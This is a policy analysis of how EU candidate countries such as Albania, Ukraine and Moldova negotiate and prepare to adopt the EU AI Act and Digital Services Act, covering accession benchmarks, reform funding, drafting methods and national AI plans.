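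Albania committed to being ready to implement all this law when it joins. It asked for transition periods and exemptions only in taxation and social policy, not on AI or platforms. Its requests included a transition period until 2056 to equalise the retirement ages of men and women. The EU replied that such a long period was unjustified. The EU treats transition periods as exceptional and limited in time and scope, and they must not change EU rules or seriously distort competition. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Ukraine's position on the same cluster also includes requests for some transition periods.

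The member states respond with a common position that sets the benchmarks. A conference between the two sides then opens the cluster, and the candidate works on the benchmarks until the EU agrees to close each chapter provisionally. According to The New Union Post, Albania closed Chapter 20, on enterprise and industry, on 13 October 2026, about 17 months after the EU set out its position on the cluster. That chapter had one closing benchmark.

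Ukraine and Moldova did much of this work before the cluster formally opened:

- **November 2025:** a preliminary draft of the EU's position on Moldova's third cluster already existed, as the Austrian Parliament's *Accession negotiations with the Republic of Moldova* (2025) records.
- **17 March 2026:** the Commission gave Ukraine draft closing conditions for three clusters, including the third. European Pravda's *EU enlargement commissioner declares all six clusters unofficially open for Ukraine* (2026) describes this as "frontloading", meaning technical talks before the formal ones.
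- **7 October 2026:** the member states' ambassadors approved the screening letters for both countries, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026).
- **13 October 2026:** the EU opened the cluster with both countries and set the criteria for closing its chapters, h.ua's *ЄС відкрив два кластери у переговорах про вступ Молдови* (2026) reports.

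Ukraine therefore had almost seven months to work towards conditions that the member states had not yet adopted. Neither its association agreement nor any step in the formal talks required this at the time, but the prospect of faster accession was enough reason to do it.

### The June 2026 position on Ukraine

The "fundamentals" cluster opens first and closes last, according to *Ukraine and Moldova open the first EU negotiations cluster*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. It covers the courts, fundamental rights, policing, public procurement, statistics and financial control. The Council of the EU's *European Union Common Position* of 12 June 2026 sets out what the EU expects of Ukraine in these areas.

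In it, the EU notes that Ukraine accepts the cluster's acquis as in force on 3 June 2026 and will be ready to implement it by the date of accession. Ukraine has therefore agreed now to a body of law that it has to apply in full only when it joins. Until then, the EU "encourages" Ukraine to bring its policies as close as possible to the EU's, and it uses benchmarks where it wants results sooner.

The list can still change after the cut-off date, and the EU ends its position by recalling that new acquis may appear between 3 June 2026 and the conclusion of the talks. The version of the AI Act that Albania accepted in 2025 did not ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, but Albania will have to apply that ban if it is still in force on the day of accession. In this respect accession is more dynamic than any of the association agreements, because new law applies without a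 committee having to add it to a list.

On digital law, the Council of the EU treats three subjects very differently:

- **Personal data:** the EU says that Ukraine "needs to fully align" with the GDPR, and urges it to adopt two draft laws swiftly, one on data protection and one on a new supervisory commission. It also makes this an interim benchmark, so Ukraine must have adopted the data protection legislation and started to implement it before the talks on the cluster can move to their next steps.
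- **Platforms:** the Digital Services Act appears under freedom of expression, where the EU merely notes Ukraine's plans to align with it. No benchmark in the cluster mentions it.
- **AI:** the EU does not mention it, even in the passages on policing and fundamental rights.

The position does not mention AI, mostly because the AI Act belongs to a different part of the negotiations, Chapter 10. International IDEA's *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* (2025) treats the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the EU's laws on media freedom and political advertising as one digital rulebook, but negotiators divide these laws between clusters. The position includes requests for changes to criminal law on cybercrime and child sexual abuse, but these do not refer to AI.

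In the accession talks, the EU invites Ukraine to send the Association Council regular, detailed written information on its progress in implementing the acquis. The two sides created the Council to run the association agreement, which covers a limited list of EU laws, so the Council will receive information on many laws outside that list. But the reports do not add laws to the agreement's annexes, so Ukraine would not be in breach of the agreement if it reported that it had fallen behind on the Digital Services Act.

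### What Chapter 10 asks on AI and platforms

The EU's May 2025 common position on Albania is the best guide to what it wants from a candidate under Chapter 10. The conditions for Ukraine and Moldova may differ, since the EU opened the chapter with them 17 months later and tailors its benchmarks to each country.

The Council of the EU devotes one sentence to the AI Act, inviting Albania to align with it. It makes a similar invitation for the Digital Services Act, which it lists with the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms), the European Media Freedom Act and a decision on radio frequencies. The EU uses stronger language on broadcasting, underlining that Albania needs to fully align with the Audiovisual Media Services Directive "as a matter of priority".

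Albania must meet two closing benchmarks, which European Movement Albania reproduces. The first requires Albania to align its laws with EU law on the independence of the regulator for "electronic communications, digital services, digital trust and cybersecurity", and on audiovisual and media services. The second requires it to show that, by accession, it will be able to enforce EU law in the same fields and its regulators will be independent.

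Neither benchmark mentions AI. The term "digital services" might cover it, but the position covers the AI Act separately, under digital transformation. On the plain wording, the EU could therefore close the chapter before Albania had an AI law. Even on platforms, the first benchmark seems to require an independent regulator rather than a full copy of the Digital Services Act, and the second concerns Albania's situation on the day of accession.

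| EU law | The 2014 agreements | Ukraine, fundamentals cluster (2026) | Albania, Chapter 10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 1995 directive as a minimum for Moldova and Georgia; cooperation for Ukraine | Full alignment with the GDPR; interim benchmark | Belongs to another chapter |
| Audiovisual media | Version from before 2018 | Stronger media regulator; interim benchmark | Full alignment as a priority; closing benchmark |
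| Digital Services Act | Not in the original lists | EU notes Ukraine's plans; no benchmark | Invitation to align; benchmarks cover "digital services" |
| AI Act | Not in the original lists | Not mentioned | Invitation to align; benchmarks do not name it |

The missing benchmark affects when Albania adopts an AI law more than whether it does. Albania has accepted the AI Act as part of the acquis, and a member state cannot opt out of the Act. But a government short of drafters and money will probably work first on the laws it needs to close a chapter, which may not include an AI law. Any member state could still object to closing the chapter on the grounds that Albania has no AI law.

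The governments of Ukraine and Moldova treat AI as part of Chapter 10. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation coordinates the country's talks on the chapter, and the ministry's *Переговори про вступ до ЄС* lists the development of AI among the chapter's subjects, along with roaming, cybersecurity and data governance. The ministry's *Ukraine's digital drive moves EU accession forward* reports that AI was also on the agenda at Ukraine's screening, along with topics such as open data and semiconductors.

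Moldova has the more ambitious timetable. Its accession programme for 2025–2029 calls for writing the Digital Services Act into national law by the end of 2026, according to Media Azi's *What are the media priorities in Moldova's National Programme for Accession*. In June 2026, the country's state secretary for digitalisation set the same deadline for provisionally closing the whole chapter and named AI and digital services among the main topics (Kalak 2026, *Moldova Aims to Close EU Digitalization Chapter by End of 2026*). The EU opened the cluster only in October, which left Moldova eleven weeks to close the chapter. Albania took well over a year to close a chapter with one benchmark, so Moldova's target looks optimistic unless early technical work has already settled most questions.

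### Money tied to reform

The EU also pays for reforms. The Ukraine Facility offers Ukraine up to €50 billion in grants and loans from 2024 to 2027, and the Growth Plan for the Western Balkans has €6 billion for the same years. Moldova has a scheme worth up to €1.9 billion. All three work in roughly the same way. The government draws up a plan of reforms with dates, the EU approves it, and the Commission pays in instalments as the government completes the steps. If a step is late, the Commission can hold back the money attached to it. In the Western Balkans, it can eventually give unclaimed money to other countries in the region.

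These payments give countries a deadline and a financial incentive for reforms that an association agreement may not mention. A step counts towards a payment only if it is in the plan, so AI rules are not automatically covered. The 13 steps Ukraine completed for one instalment included a law on the cybersecurity of state systems and critical infrastructure and an action plan for putting public services online. Ukraine could carry out both of these digital reforms without adopting any rules from the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

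The funding plans and the accession talks overlap. In the June 2026 position, the Council of the EU asks Ukraine to reform its agency for seized assets "in line with the Ukraine Plan", the document that sets the Facility's conditions. In its Chapter 10 action list, the Government of Moldova marks both the Growth Plan and the association agreement as sources of measures. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a government passed a given law because of its funding plan, the accession talks or the association agreement. But if a candidate adopts an AI law that has a deadline in its funding plan, the association agreement is an unlikely cause.

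The Digital Europe Programme, which funds work on AI, supercomputing, cybersecurity and digital skills, puts less pressure on non-members to adopt EU rules. The EU invites Albania to make full use of the programme, but a non-member can join by signing an agreement and paying a contribution, without first passing an AI law. The programme may still help non-members align with EU rules by funding some of the expertise their regulators need.

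Governments also don't know how much EU money they will receive after 2027. The New Union Post reported in October 2026 that the latest negotiating text in the Council for the EU's 2028–2034 budget "drastically cuts" funding for enlargement. If the final budget does the same, the EU will have less money to offer for reforms just as most of the AI Act's remaining rules begin to apply.

### Early access to EU policies

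Gradual integration lets a candidate take part in some EU policies before it joins. The Commission covered it in the pre-enlargement policy reviews it presented in October 2026. The New Union Post says the reviews also cover safeguards and passerelle clauses. Passerelle clauses are treaty provisions that let member states replace unanimous voting with majority voting in some areas without rewriting the treaties.

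Ukraine and Moldova adopted EU roaming rules, and their citizens got cheaper calls in return. An equivalent benefit is harder to identify for AI. A non-EU company that sells an AI system in the EU must comply with the AI Act whatever the law in its own country. If Albania copied the act, Albanian companies would have to meet the same requirements at home but would gain no easier access to the EU market. The EU could change this by recognising Albanian testing bodies, which the act allows if the two sides conclude an agreement. Ukraine might obtain such recognition for its own testing bodies through the agreement on industrial products planned under Article 57.

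The most valuable help the EU could offer with platform regulation is its own supervision. Albania can require a large social network to assess the risks it poses to Albanian users, but has little leverage if the company ignores the requirement. The Commission has much more leverage and could in principle consider Albanian users when it supervises the largest services, but Albania's parliament cannot arrange this alone.

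Smaller steps, such as joining EU programmes and expert groups, are easier. Ukraine asked for faster access to both at its Chapter 10 screening, and Kalak describes Moldova's wish to join the EU's "artificial intelligence governance ecosystem". Officials who attend such groups learn how member states interpret the AI Act before they have to apply it themselves. But under the act, only member states have voting seats on the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate.

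## How a state can adopt an EU regulation before it applies there

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, ends with the standard statement that it is "directly applicable in all Member States", as every EU regulation is. EU regulations will not apply in this way in Albania until it joins. The whole AI Act will then apply there at once, so the government has to prepare beforehand, including by having a regulator ready to enforce it. Anything Albania's parliament passes before accession is Albanian law, even if it copies the EU text word for word.

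The EU has issued no official guidance on how a state can adopt a regulation before it applies there, according to *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026), a paper for the digital-rights organisation SHARE Foundation. The EU designed its negotiating chapters when most of its laws were directives, and it has since adopted more than thirty major digital regulations. Older national manuals do not solve the problem either. The Government of Kosovo's *Practical Guidelines for Legal Aproximation* (2014) states that a country must align its entire legislation with EU law before it joins, but no country can do that literally with the AI Act, because parts of the act only work inside the EU.

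Earlier candidates faced the same difficulty. Before it joined in 2004, Estonia passed national laws to give effect to EU regulations. D'Sa and Laffranque (2002) report that its government intended to repeal or otherwise cancel all of these laws on the day of accession. Doing so makes sense because a national duplicate tends to conceal the EU origin of a regulation's rules from the people who have to follow them, and the Court of Justice held in *Variola* (1973) that member states may not do this. A candidate's copy of a regulation is therefore a temporary law, to be removed when the candidate joins.

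### Drafting methods and stand-by acts

Krivokapić and Muftić distinguish three drafting methods. The simplest is what they call transposition, which is copying the EU's wording into national law. EU lawyers usually use the term more broadly, for any way of writing a directive into national law. A literal copy is easy to compare with the original, and judges can use EU guidance to interpret it. But the copied definitions can fail to fit the national market. The AI Act, reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "placing on the market" as making a system available for the first time on the Union market. A company that sells a system only in Albania never does this, so a literal Albanian copy would not cover it.

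If Albania copies the AI Act and replaces "Union" with "Albania", EU companies become foreign companies under the Albanian law. The AI Act requires a non-EU company that provides high-risk AI systems to appoint a representative in the EU. Under the Albanian version, a German provider would need a representative in Albania, and its Albanian distributor would take on the duties of an importer. Some companies might decide that a country of under three million people is too small to justify the extra work. Albania could avoid this by treating EU companies as domestic ones, but the EU would not have to do the same for Albanian companies.

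A country can also write its own rules with the same substance, which Krivokapić and Muftić call pre-formulation. Drafters can then use the country's own legal terms and fit the rules into its existing codes. But the result is harder to check, and small differences in wording can change the substance. Ukraine may find this especially difficult because it has about 170,000 pages of EU law to integrate, and Green Deal Ukraina's *Importance of Legal Technique in the EU Accession Negotiations* warns that its tradition of highly detailed, codified laws could slow the process. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A drafter used to detailed rules might prefer a percentage, but almost any percentage would be wrong for some systems.

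The remaining method is referencing, in which a national law points to the EU text instead of repeating it. Krivokapić and Muftić consider this rare and hard to apply, because EU law is complex and national constitutions limit its use. A reference to the AI Act as it stood on a certain date goes out of date just as a copy does. Referring to the act "as amended" avoids this but creates a constitutional problem, because EU legislators can then change the country's law without a vote in its parliament or any say from the country in what they decide.

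A stand-by act is a national law that parliament passes before accession but that takes effect only when the state joins. It typically covers what a regulation leaves to each member state, such as which authority will enforce it, what powers that authority has and how people can appeal. It can also repeal national rules that conflict with the regulation, including any temporary copy of it. Existing member states used the same technique for Croatia's accession in 2013, when they had to pass certain legal adjustments in advance and apply them from the day Croatia joined.

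A stand-by act can be short and doesn't need constant rewriting. But it protects nobody until accession, and Kosovo, which is not yet a candidate, does not know when that will be.

### The SHARE Foundation's scheme

Krivokapić and Muftić recommend different approaches for different laws, depending on who enforces the EU act, how high a priority it is for the country and how soon the country is likely to join the EU.

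Who enforces an EU law matters for early adoption because a candidate country can create a national regulator but cannot replicate the European Commission. National authorities do nearly all the enforcement of the GDPR, while the Commission does nearly all of it under the Digital Markets Act. They share enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. A law's priority depends on whether it protects fundamental rights, whether it benefits the domestic economy and whether the country can realistically carry it out. Krivokapić and Muftić consider Montenegro and Albania close to accession, and Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo at least five to ten years away.

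| Who enforces the EU act | Priority | Accession | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities (GDPR) | High | Near or distant | Adopt the full substance in national law |
| National authorities and the Commission (Digital Services Act, AI Act) | Medium to high | Near | Pass stand-by acts and prepare institutions |
| National authorities and the Commission | High | Distant | Identify gaps and set up institutions, then pass temporary laws or adopt selected rules |
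| The Commission (Digital Markets Act) | Low to medium | Near | Align very little; prepare institutions |
| The Commission | Medium | Distant | Adjust existing sector laws in the country's own terms |
| Separate group for resilience and security (such as the EU's rules on banks' IT systems) | High | Any | Adopt all or most of it |

The table omits Ukraine and Moldova, which have political momentum but face serious institutional and geopolitical constraints. In the text, Krivokapić and Muftić suggest a hybrid approach in which the two countries would adopt selected rules now in urgent areas, such as platform oversight and election integrity, and build up their regulators. Stand-by acts alone could leave those areas unregulated while both countries face foreign disinformation.

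Priority plays a limited role in the scheme. The table pairs each combination of enforcement type and timing with only one level of priority, so it doesn't show how the advice would change if a government gave a law higher or lower priority. This is unfortunate because priority includes political and institutional feasibility, which the paper describes as often the most decisive filter. For example, a ministry with only a few lawyers probably needs different advice from a well-staffed one.

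A bigger problem for AI is that the scheme classifies each act as a whole. It puts the AI Act in the shared category, but some parts of the act depend almost entirely on national authorities and others almost entirely on the Commission.

### The AI Act, part by part

The bans on certain AI practices are the easiest part of the regulation to copy. A parliament can forbid social scoring, and a national regulator can act against an agency that does it, without help from any EU body. Some bans rely on definitions in other EU laws. The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, for instance, uses a definition from a 2011 directive, so a country must copy that definition too or use its own. Judges in a candidate country cannot ask the Court of Justice what a ban means, so their interpretations may diverge from the EU's.

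A national law can require the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, to manage risks, check its data, keep records and allow for human oversight. It cannot supply the technical detail, which in the EU comes from harmonised standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A candidate country can give the standards legal effect at home once they exist, but until then its companies and inspectors have to work from the law's general wording.

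Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most uses outside regulated products, the provider does this assessment itself, and a national copy of the regulation can require the same. Certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices may need to be assessed by an outside testing body. A candidate country can license such bodies, but it cannot make them "notified bodies", whose certificates count throughout the EU. Unless the EU has agreed to recognise Serbian testing bodies, a Serbian company with a Serbian certificate would have to pay for a second assessment before selling in Croatia.

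The candidate can at least accept EU certificates, so products from the EU do not need a second assessment. It can also organise its testing bodies by the categories the EU introduced in 2026. These include separate codes for emotion recognition, for systems that process images and video, and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that already has the right expertise could then apply for EU status soon after accession.

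A national market surveillance authority can demand documents from companies, inspect AI systems and order dangerous ones off the national market. It needs general powers over products to do this, and the AI Act takes those from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, so a candidate would do well to adopt that regulation first. But the candidate's authority has to work largely alone. If a member state's authority suspects OpenAI of an infringement, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The office would have no duty to answer the same request from a Moldovan authority.

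The Commission has the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the rules for them became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A candidate country could give the same task to a national regulator, but that regulator would have to assess some of the world's most advanced AI with a fraction of the Commission's staff and leverage. It would also lose the task when the country joined the EU. Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidates not to duplicate the Commission's functions. Duplication would also add little here, because a company that offers the same model in the EU already has to follow the EU's rules there.

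In July 2026 the EU extended the AI Office's exclusive role to many AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and to AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. This makes the AI Act more like the Digital Markets Act than it was a month earlier, when Krivokapić and Muftić published their scheme. National authorities still supervise most employers, schools and public bodies that use these systems, and a candidate country can prepare for that work.

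Even after accession, a country needs its own law on fines, because Article 99 of the AI Act requires each member state to lay down rules on penalties within the act's limits. A candidate can set fines now at a level that suits its economy and put the EU's levels in a stand-by act. It will struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no office or assets in the country. It also cannot reproduce the Commission's own fines, which go into the EU budget. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, national penalties for breaking the newest bans may be criminal, but the EU does not require this.

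The scheme therefore leads to different advice for different parts of the AI Act. The bans most resemble the GDPR, which Krivokapić and Muftić would have every candidate adopt in full, while the rules on general-purpose models are closest to the Digital Markets Act, which they would have Montenegro and Albania adopt little of. A government that announces it will adopt the AI Act could mean anything from enacting a short list of bans to copying nearly the whole act.

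### The 2026 amendment and early copies

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 text | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems by use, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
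| A national test environment for new AI systems (a "regulatory sandbox") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No such bans | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union said it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities. So countries that had voted on the Act and had the Commission's support were not ready for it either.

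The new dates also changed during the EU's negotiations. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules when standards and other support were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A candidate country that copied the Commission's proposal would have adopted a mechanism that never became EU law.

Suppose a candidate had copied the 2024 text in 2025, including its dates. Its companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026, sixteen months before their competitors in the EU and with hardly any standards to follow. The country would not have broken any promise to the EU, but its law would now differ from the EU's in both directions. It would be too strict in some places:

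- The EU clarified its definition of a safety component, which had risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Software that only makes a lift more convenient, for instance, now clearly falls outside it unless its failure would endanger people.
- Employers now have to support their staff in learning about AI, instead of ensuring a sufficient level of knowledge.
- Most requirements for AI in machinery will move into the EU's separate law on machinery.

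The same copy would be too lenient in another respect, because it would lack the two bans that the EU added in 2026.

How easily the country could fix this depends on how it drafted the law. If the law copied the regulation word for word, parliament would have to amend it line by line. If the law let the government set the starting dates, a decree could postpone them within weeks, but parliament would still have to deal with the substantive changes. A reference to the AI Act "as amended" would bring in every change automatically, including two new bans that parliament had never voted on. A stand-by act would need the least work, but someone would still have to check that it did not give the national regulator tasks that now belong to the AI Office.

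When a state joins the EU, the regulation replaces the state's own copy of it. The frontrunners could join before a copy has been of much use to them. In November 2025, Montenegro wanted to finish its accession talks by the end of 2026, Albania in 2027, and Ukraine and Moldova in 2028, according to Agerpres' *Europe's next chapter* (2025). Member states must then ratify an accession treaty. Croatia joined two years after finishing its talks. At that pace, even Montenegro would join after August 2028, so all the high-risk rules would apply there from the first day.

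Older products pose a less obvious problem. High-risk systems that are on the Union market before the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A system sold only in Montenegro is not on the Union market, so on a literal reading it would not be exempt when Montenegro joins, while an equally old system sold in Croatia would be. The accession treaty could correct this if the negotiators notice it.

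### How officials check alignment

The usual tool for checking a draft law is a table of concordance. It lists each provision of the EU act next to the matching national provision and states how well they match. An invented extract for the AI Act might look like this:

| AI Act | Draft national law | Match | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(9), "placing on the market" | Article 4 | Partial | Refers to the national market |
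| Article 5(1)(c), social scoring | Article 7 | Full | |
| Article 75, powers of the AI Office | None | Not applicable | Applies from accession |
| Article 99, fines | Article 52 | Partial | Lower maximum until accession |

In Moldova, officials check draft laws for compatibility with EU law and with the country's agreements with the EU, especially the association agreement. The State Chancellery of Moldova (2023) has an internal method for these checks, which builds on a 2017 law and a 2018 government decision. Tables that match a draft law to an EU act also help explain where the law came from. If a bill on AI comes with such a table, its drafters clearly worked from the EU act.

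Such a table measures wording much better than effect. If the drafters had copied the phrase "Union market" literally, they could have marked the first row as a full match, but the law would not have covered companies that sell only at home. Officials who want to show full matches therefore have an incentive to copy word for word, even where this makes the law worse. The table also goes out of date whenever the EU amends the act.

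Comparing texts by hand takes a lot of time. *The role of AI in the EU accession process* (Kurdgelashvili, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Moldova still relied on legal experts to do it without AI. It attributes this to a lack of money, infrastructure and expertise, and to the view that screening is a legal and political task. Albania, by contrast, had announced in December 2023 that it planned to have ChatGPT translate EU laws into Albanian and identify the changes that national law would need, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023).

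By June 2026, the Commission was using its own AI tool to analyse whether candidate countries' laws match EU rules, as the departments responsible faced a growing workload (Laranjeira, 2026, *Bruxelas usa IA para acelerar adesões à União Europeia*). The candidates urged caution. *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a similar draft Commission plan for member states, in which AI would help them write EU law into national law, supporting human oversight but not replacing it.

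Such tools should be good at spotting a missing article or an outdated definition, which is what a country needs after an amendment like the one in 2026. However, a statute does not show whether the regulator has any staff, or whether a minister privately pressures it. College of Europe's *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe* criticizes Albania's plans on related grounds, arguing that accession is a political process and that someone needs to check ChatGPT's interpretations closely. Candidates may also start drafting laws to suit the Commission's tool. If it scores close copies highly, they will have even more reason to copy word for word.

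In its annual reports on each candidate, the Commission assesses more than the text of the country's laws. Bruegel's *EU candidate countries acquis alignment dataset (2020-2025)* (2026) turns these written assessments into scores that readers can compare across eight countries. The scores measure preparedness in broad policy areas, so they are of little use for checking whether a country has adopted a particular part of the AI Act.

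### Copying early or waiting

The best argument for adopting EU rules early is probably that it gives regulators practice. Krivokapić and Muftić point out that when a country starts preparing for accession, the authorities that will enforce EU digital law are often incomplete and sometimes do not exist yet. Setting one up takes years, because it needs a budget, a clear mandate and people who have handled real cases. A regulator that has enforced a simple national ban on social scoring for three years will be better prepared for the full AI Act than one that starts work on accession day.

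Waiting also does more harm the further away accession is. If Bosnia and Herzegovina passed only stand-by acts, people there might have no AI rules until well into the 2030s. Krivokapić and Muftić worry that governments will in the meantime pass their own rules that conflict with EU law or threaten fundamental rights. An imperfect copy of the AI Act may be better than such rules.

Adopting EU rules early could also bring economic benefits, but for now these are mostly hoped for. The Commission was considering giving candidates that carry out reforms more EU funding, better trade terms and partial access to the single market, according to Gazeta Tema's *Inside the EU's latest plan to keep would-be members close* (2026). The plan does not appear to offer anything specific for adopting AI rules.

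Krivokapić and Muftić want the EU to sign agreements on digital governance with each Western Balkan country. Their model is the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate roaming agreements with these countries. Each country would have to keep up with EU law, and the EU could suspend the benefits if it did not. A government with such an agreement would have a much stronger reason to copy the AI Act early and keep its copy up to date.

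The case for waiting is that copying a regulation takes time and money, and the EU is likely to change it again. Drafters have to work on the copy when parliament passes it, whenever the EU amends the original, and when parliament repeals it. Companies that sell only at home also face new costs. Krivokapić and Muftić themselves warn that complex new duties can overload weak institutions and set back reforms already under way. A candidate country with few AI specialists may well do more good by assigning them to data protection, where the EU already expects results.

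Alignment also carries a political risk, because a law that works well under an independent regulator can be dangerous under one that takes orders from the government, particularly if the law covers online speech. Krivokapić and Muftić propose a monitoring body that would warn the EU when a country uses alignment for unrelated purposes, but an outside body could do little more than issue warnings.

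These arguments favour early enforcement for some parts of the AI Act but not others. The bans are worth copying early in almost any candidate country, because they are short, the EU has so far added to them rather than postponed them, and a regulator can apply them without technical standards. The high-risk duties are a poor choice for early enforcement while most of the standards are missing. A parliament could still pass them now and let the government set the starting date, no earlier than the EU's. Montenegro, if it joins within a few years, could reasonably skip that step and rely on a stand-by act, provided it starts hiring inspectors now.

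## AI and platform laws in candidate and neighbouring states

Governments in the EU's neighbourhood have produced more AI strategies than AI laws. A strategy may set a ministry's priorities, but it does not bind companies as a law does. Binding rules on online platforms are more common than binding AI laws, although some are based only slightly on the Digital Services Act.

### Ukraine's two-stage plan

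Ukraine's government decided early to adopt an AI law but deliberately delayed writing it. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) proposed preparing companies first and legislating afterwards. The ministry issued it for consultation and specified that it was not an official policy document under Ukrainian law, so the plan was not binding, even on the ministry. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, argued that drastic moves could slow the sector down. According to the ministry, he promised "a law analogous to the European AI Act" once companies were ready.

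*AI regulation* (2025), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, sets out a two-stage plan for Ukraine to develop a culture of self-regulation by 2027 and bring its legislation into line with EU standards on AI by 2030.

AI-specific measures in the first stage are all voluntary, though existing laws, such as those on personal data, still apply. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) describe the main tools in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*. Developers can rate their own systems as low, medium or high risk using a method based on HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's framework for assessing how AI affects human rights. They can also publish details of their training data and algorithms. Companies that sign a December 2024 code of conduct commit to managing risks and reporting on how well they follow the code.

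The ministry also runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under state supervision before selling them. According to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*, the sandbox received 90 applications in its first year, and 15 products passed an audit by outside experts. Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, so at most about 6% of them have had a product pass the audit.

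For the second stage, the ministry wants a law with duties that depend on risk, later starting dates for some provisions, and an authority that can inspect products and impose sanctions. The law would exempt defence, as the AI Act does. In a country at war, this would probably exclude much of the most advanced AI work.

The EU is helping Ukraine write the AI Act into its national law. In July 2025 the ministry began a partnership to get expert help with this under the EU4Digital Facility, a programme that the European Commission supports. More than 150 people came to the first workshops that October, including officials from several ministries, parliament, the ombudsman's office and the telecoms regulator. Later that month the ministry announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where only member states can vote.

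### Why Ukraine started drafting in 2026

As late as June 2025, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, was sceptical about copying the EU. NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) reports that he ruled out adopting European acts word for word and said Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need strict regulation. But he accepted that companies using AI and data needed some legal framework.

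The accession process then made the AI law a formal commitment. According to the KSE Institute (2026), the government adopted its national programme for adopting EU law on 1 April 2026, which lists every law parliament must pass and every institution Ukraine must build. SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports that one of those laws is a separate statute on AI. A working group of more than 100 people first met in June to discuss the bill's concept and structure. The ministry wants the group to write the law during 2026 and describes the country as ready for "clear legislative rules".

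SUD.UA also reports that AI was among the accession conditions that the Commission gave Ukraine in March. If so, the EU may be asking more of Ukraine than of Albania, whose benchmarks do not mention AI. But SUD.UA does not quote the condition, which may be only an invitation to align.

The ministry originally expected the first stage to last two to three years from 2024, so drafting in 2026 is at the early end of its plan and less of a change of pace than it appears. The accession process has mainly made the law harder to postpone. Without that process, a minister who doubted the need for strict rules could have postponed the 2030 date.

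### What compliance might cost Ukrainian companies

Stanislav Yukhymenko of Ukraine's Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting estimates that the AI Act would cost Ukrainian businesses tens of millions of euros over three to five years if 10–15% of the country's AI companies develop high-risk systems (European Pravda, *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?*, 2026). For many of the other companies, he expects compliance to be "less about money and more about discipline and time".

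The result depends heavily on the assumed 10–15% share, which corresponds to roughly 24 to 36 companies. If "tens of millions" means €20–90 million and these companies paid all of it, the average bill would be between €0.6 million and €3.8 million. A large software company could absorb that, but many start-ups could not. Spread over the whole sector, the annual cost would be about 1–8% of the market's 2025 value, which European Pravda puts at nearly $420 million.

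This is an estimate of what the AI Act costs, not of what a Ukrainian AI law would add. A significant share of the sector already exports or plans to, and exporters to the EU have to comply with the act anyway, so a national law would mostly add costs for companies that sell only in Ukraine. But the 10–15% refers to AI companies, and the act also puts duties on the banks, employers and public bodies that use high-risk systems. The estimate dates from January 2026, six months before the EU narrowed some of the high-risk rules.

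Yukhymenko thinks Ukraine will inevitably align with the act and that only the timing is undecided. He sees the EU's own delays as a chance for Ukraine to take its time.

### Ukraine's rules for platforms

Ukraine had not adopted the Digital Services Act by June 2026, when the EU noted Ukraine's plans to do so. The country's media law, in force since March 2023, follows the EU's audiovisual directive and covers video-sharing platforms. The law gives the national broadcasting council some authority over these platforms, but Ukraine has little leverage over services based abroad.

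In Ukraine's AI white paper, the ministry proposed that reputable non-governmental organisations review complaints about AI-related human rights violations and pass them on to platforms, which would cooperate voluntarily. This is a modest substitute for the Digital Services Act's system of "trusted flaggers", who are appointed by national authorities and whose reports platforms must deal with first.

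Members of parliament have been more concerned with Telegram, which many Ukrainians use for news and which the security services regard as a risk. A bill from March 2024 would require platforms to name a representative in Ukraine and disclose who owns them. In September 2024 the authorities restricted Telegram on official devices. Ukraine would have had reason to take these steps even without any prospect of joining the EU.

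### Moldova

Moldova has taken much the same steps as Ukraine, some a few months later and others earlier. It had no AI law in 2026, according to Ciobanu's *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*. The government published its own white paper on AI and data in October 2024. In April 2026 it set up a body of several ministries to coordinate AI policy. The body's priorities include choosing the authority that will enforce the future rules.

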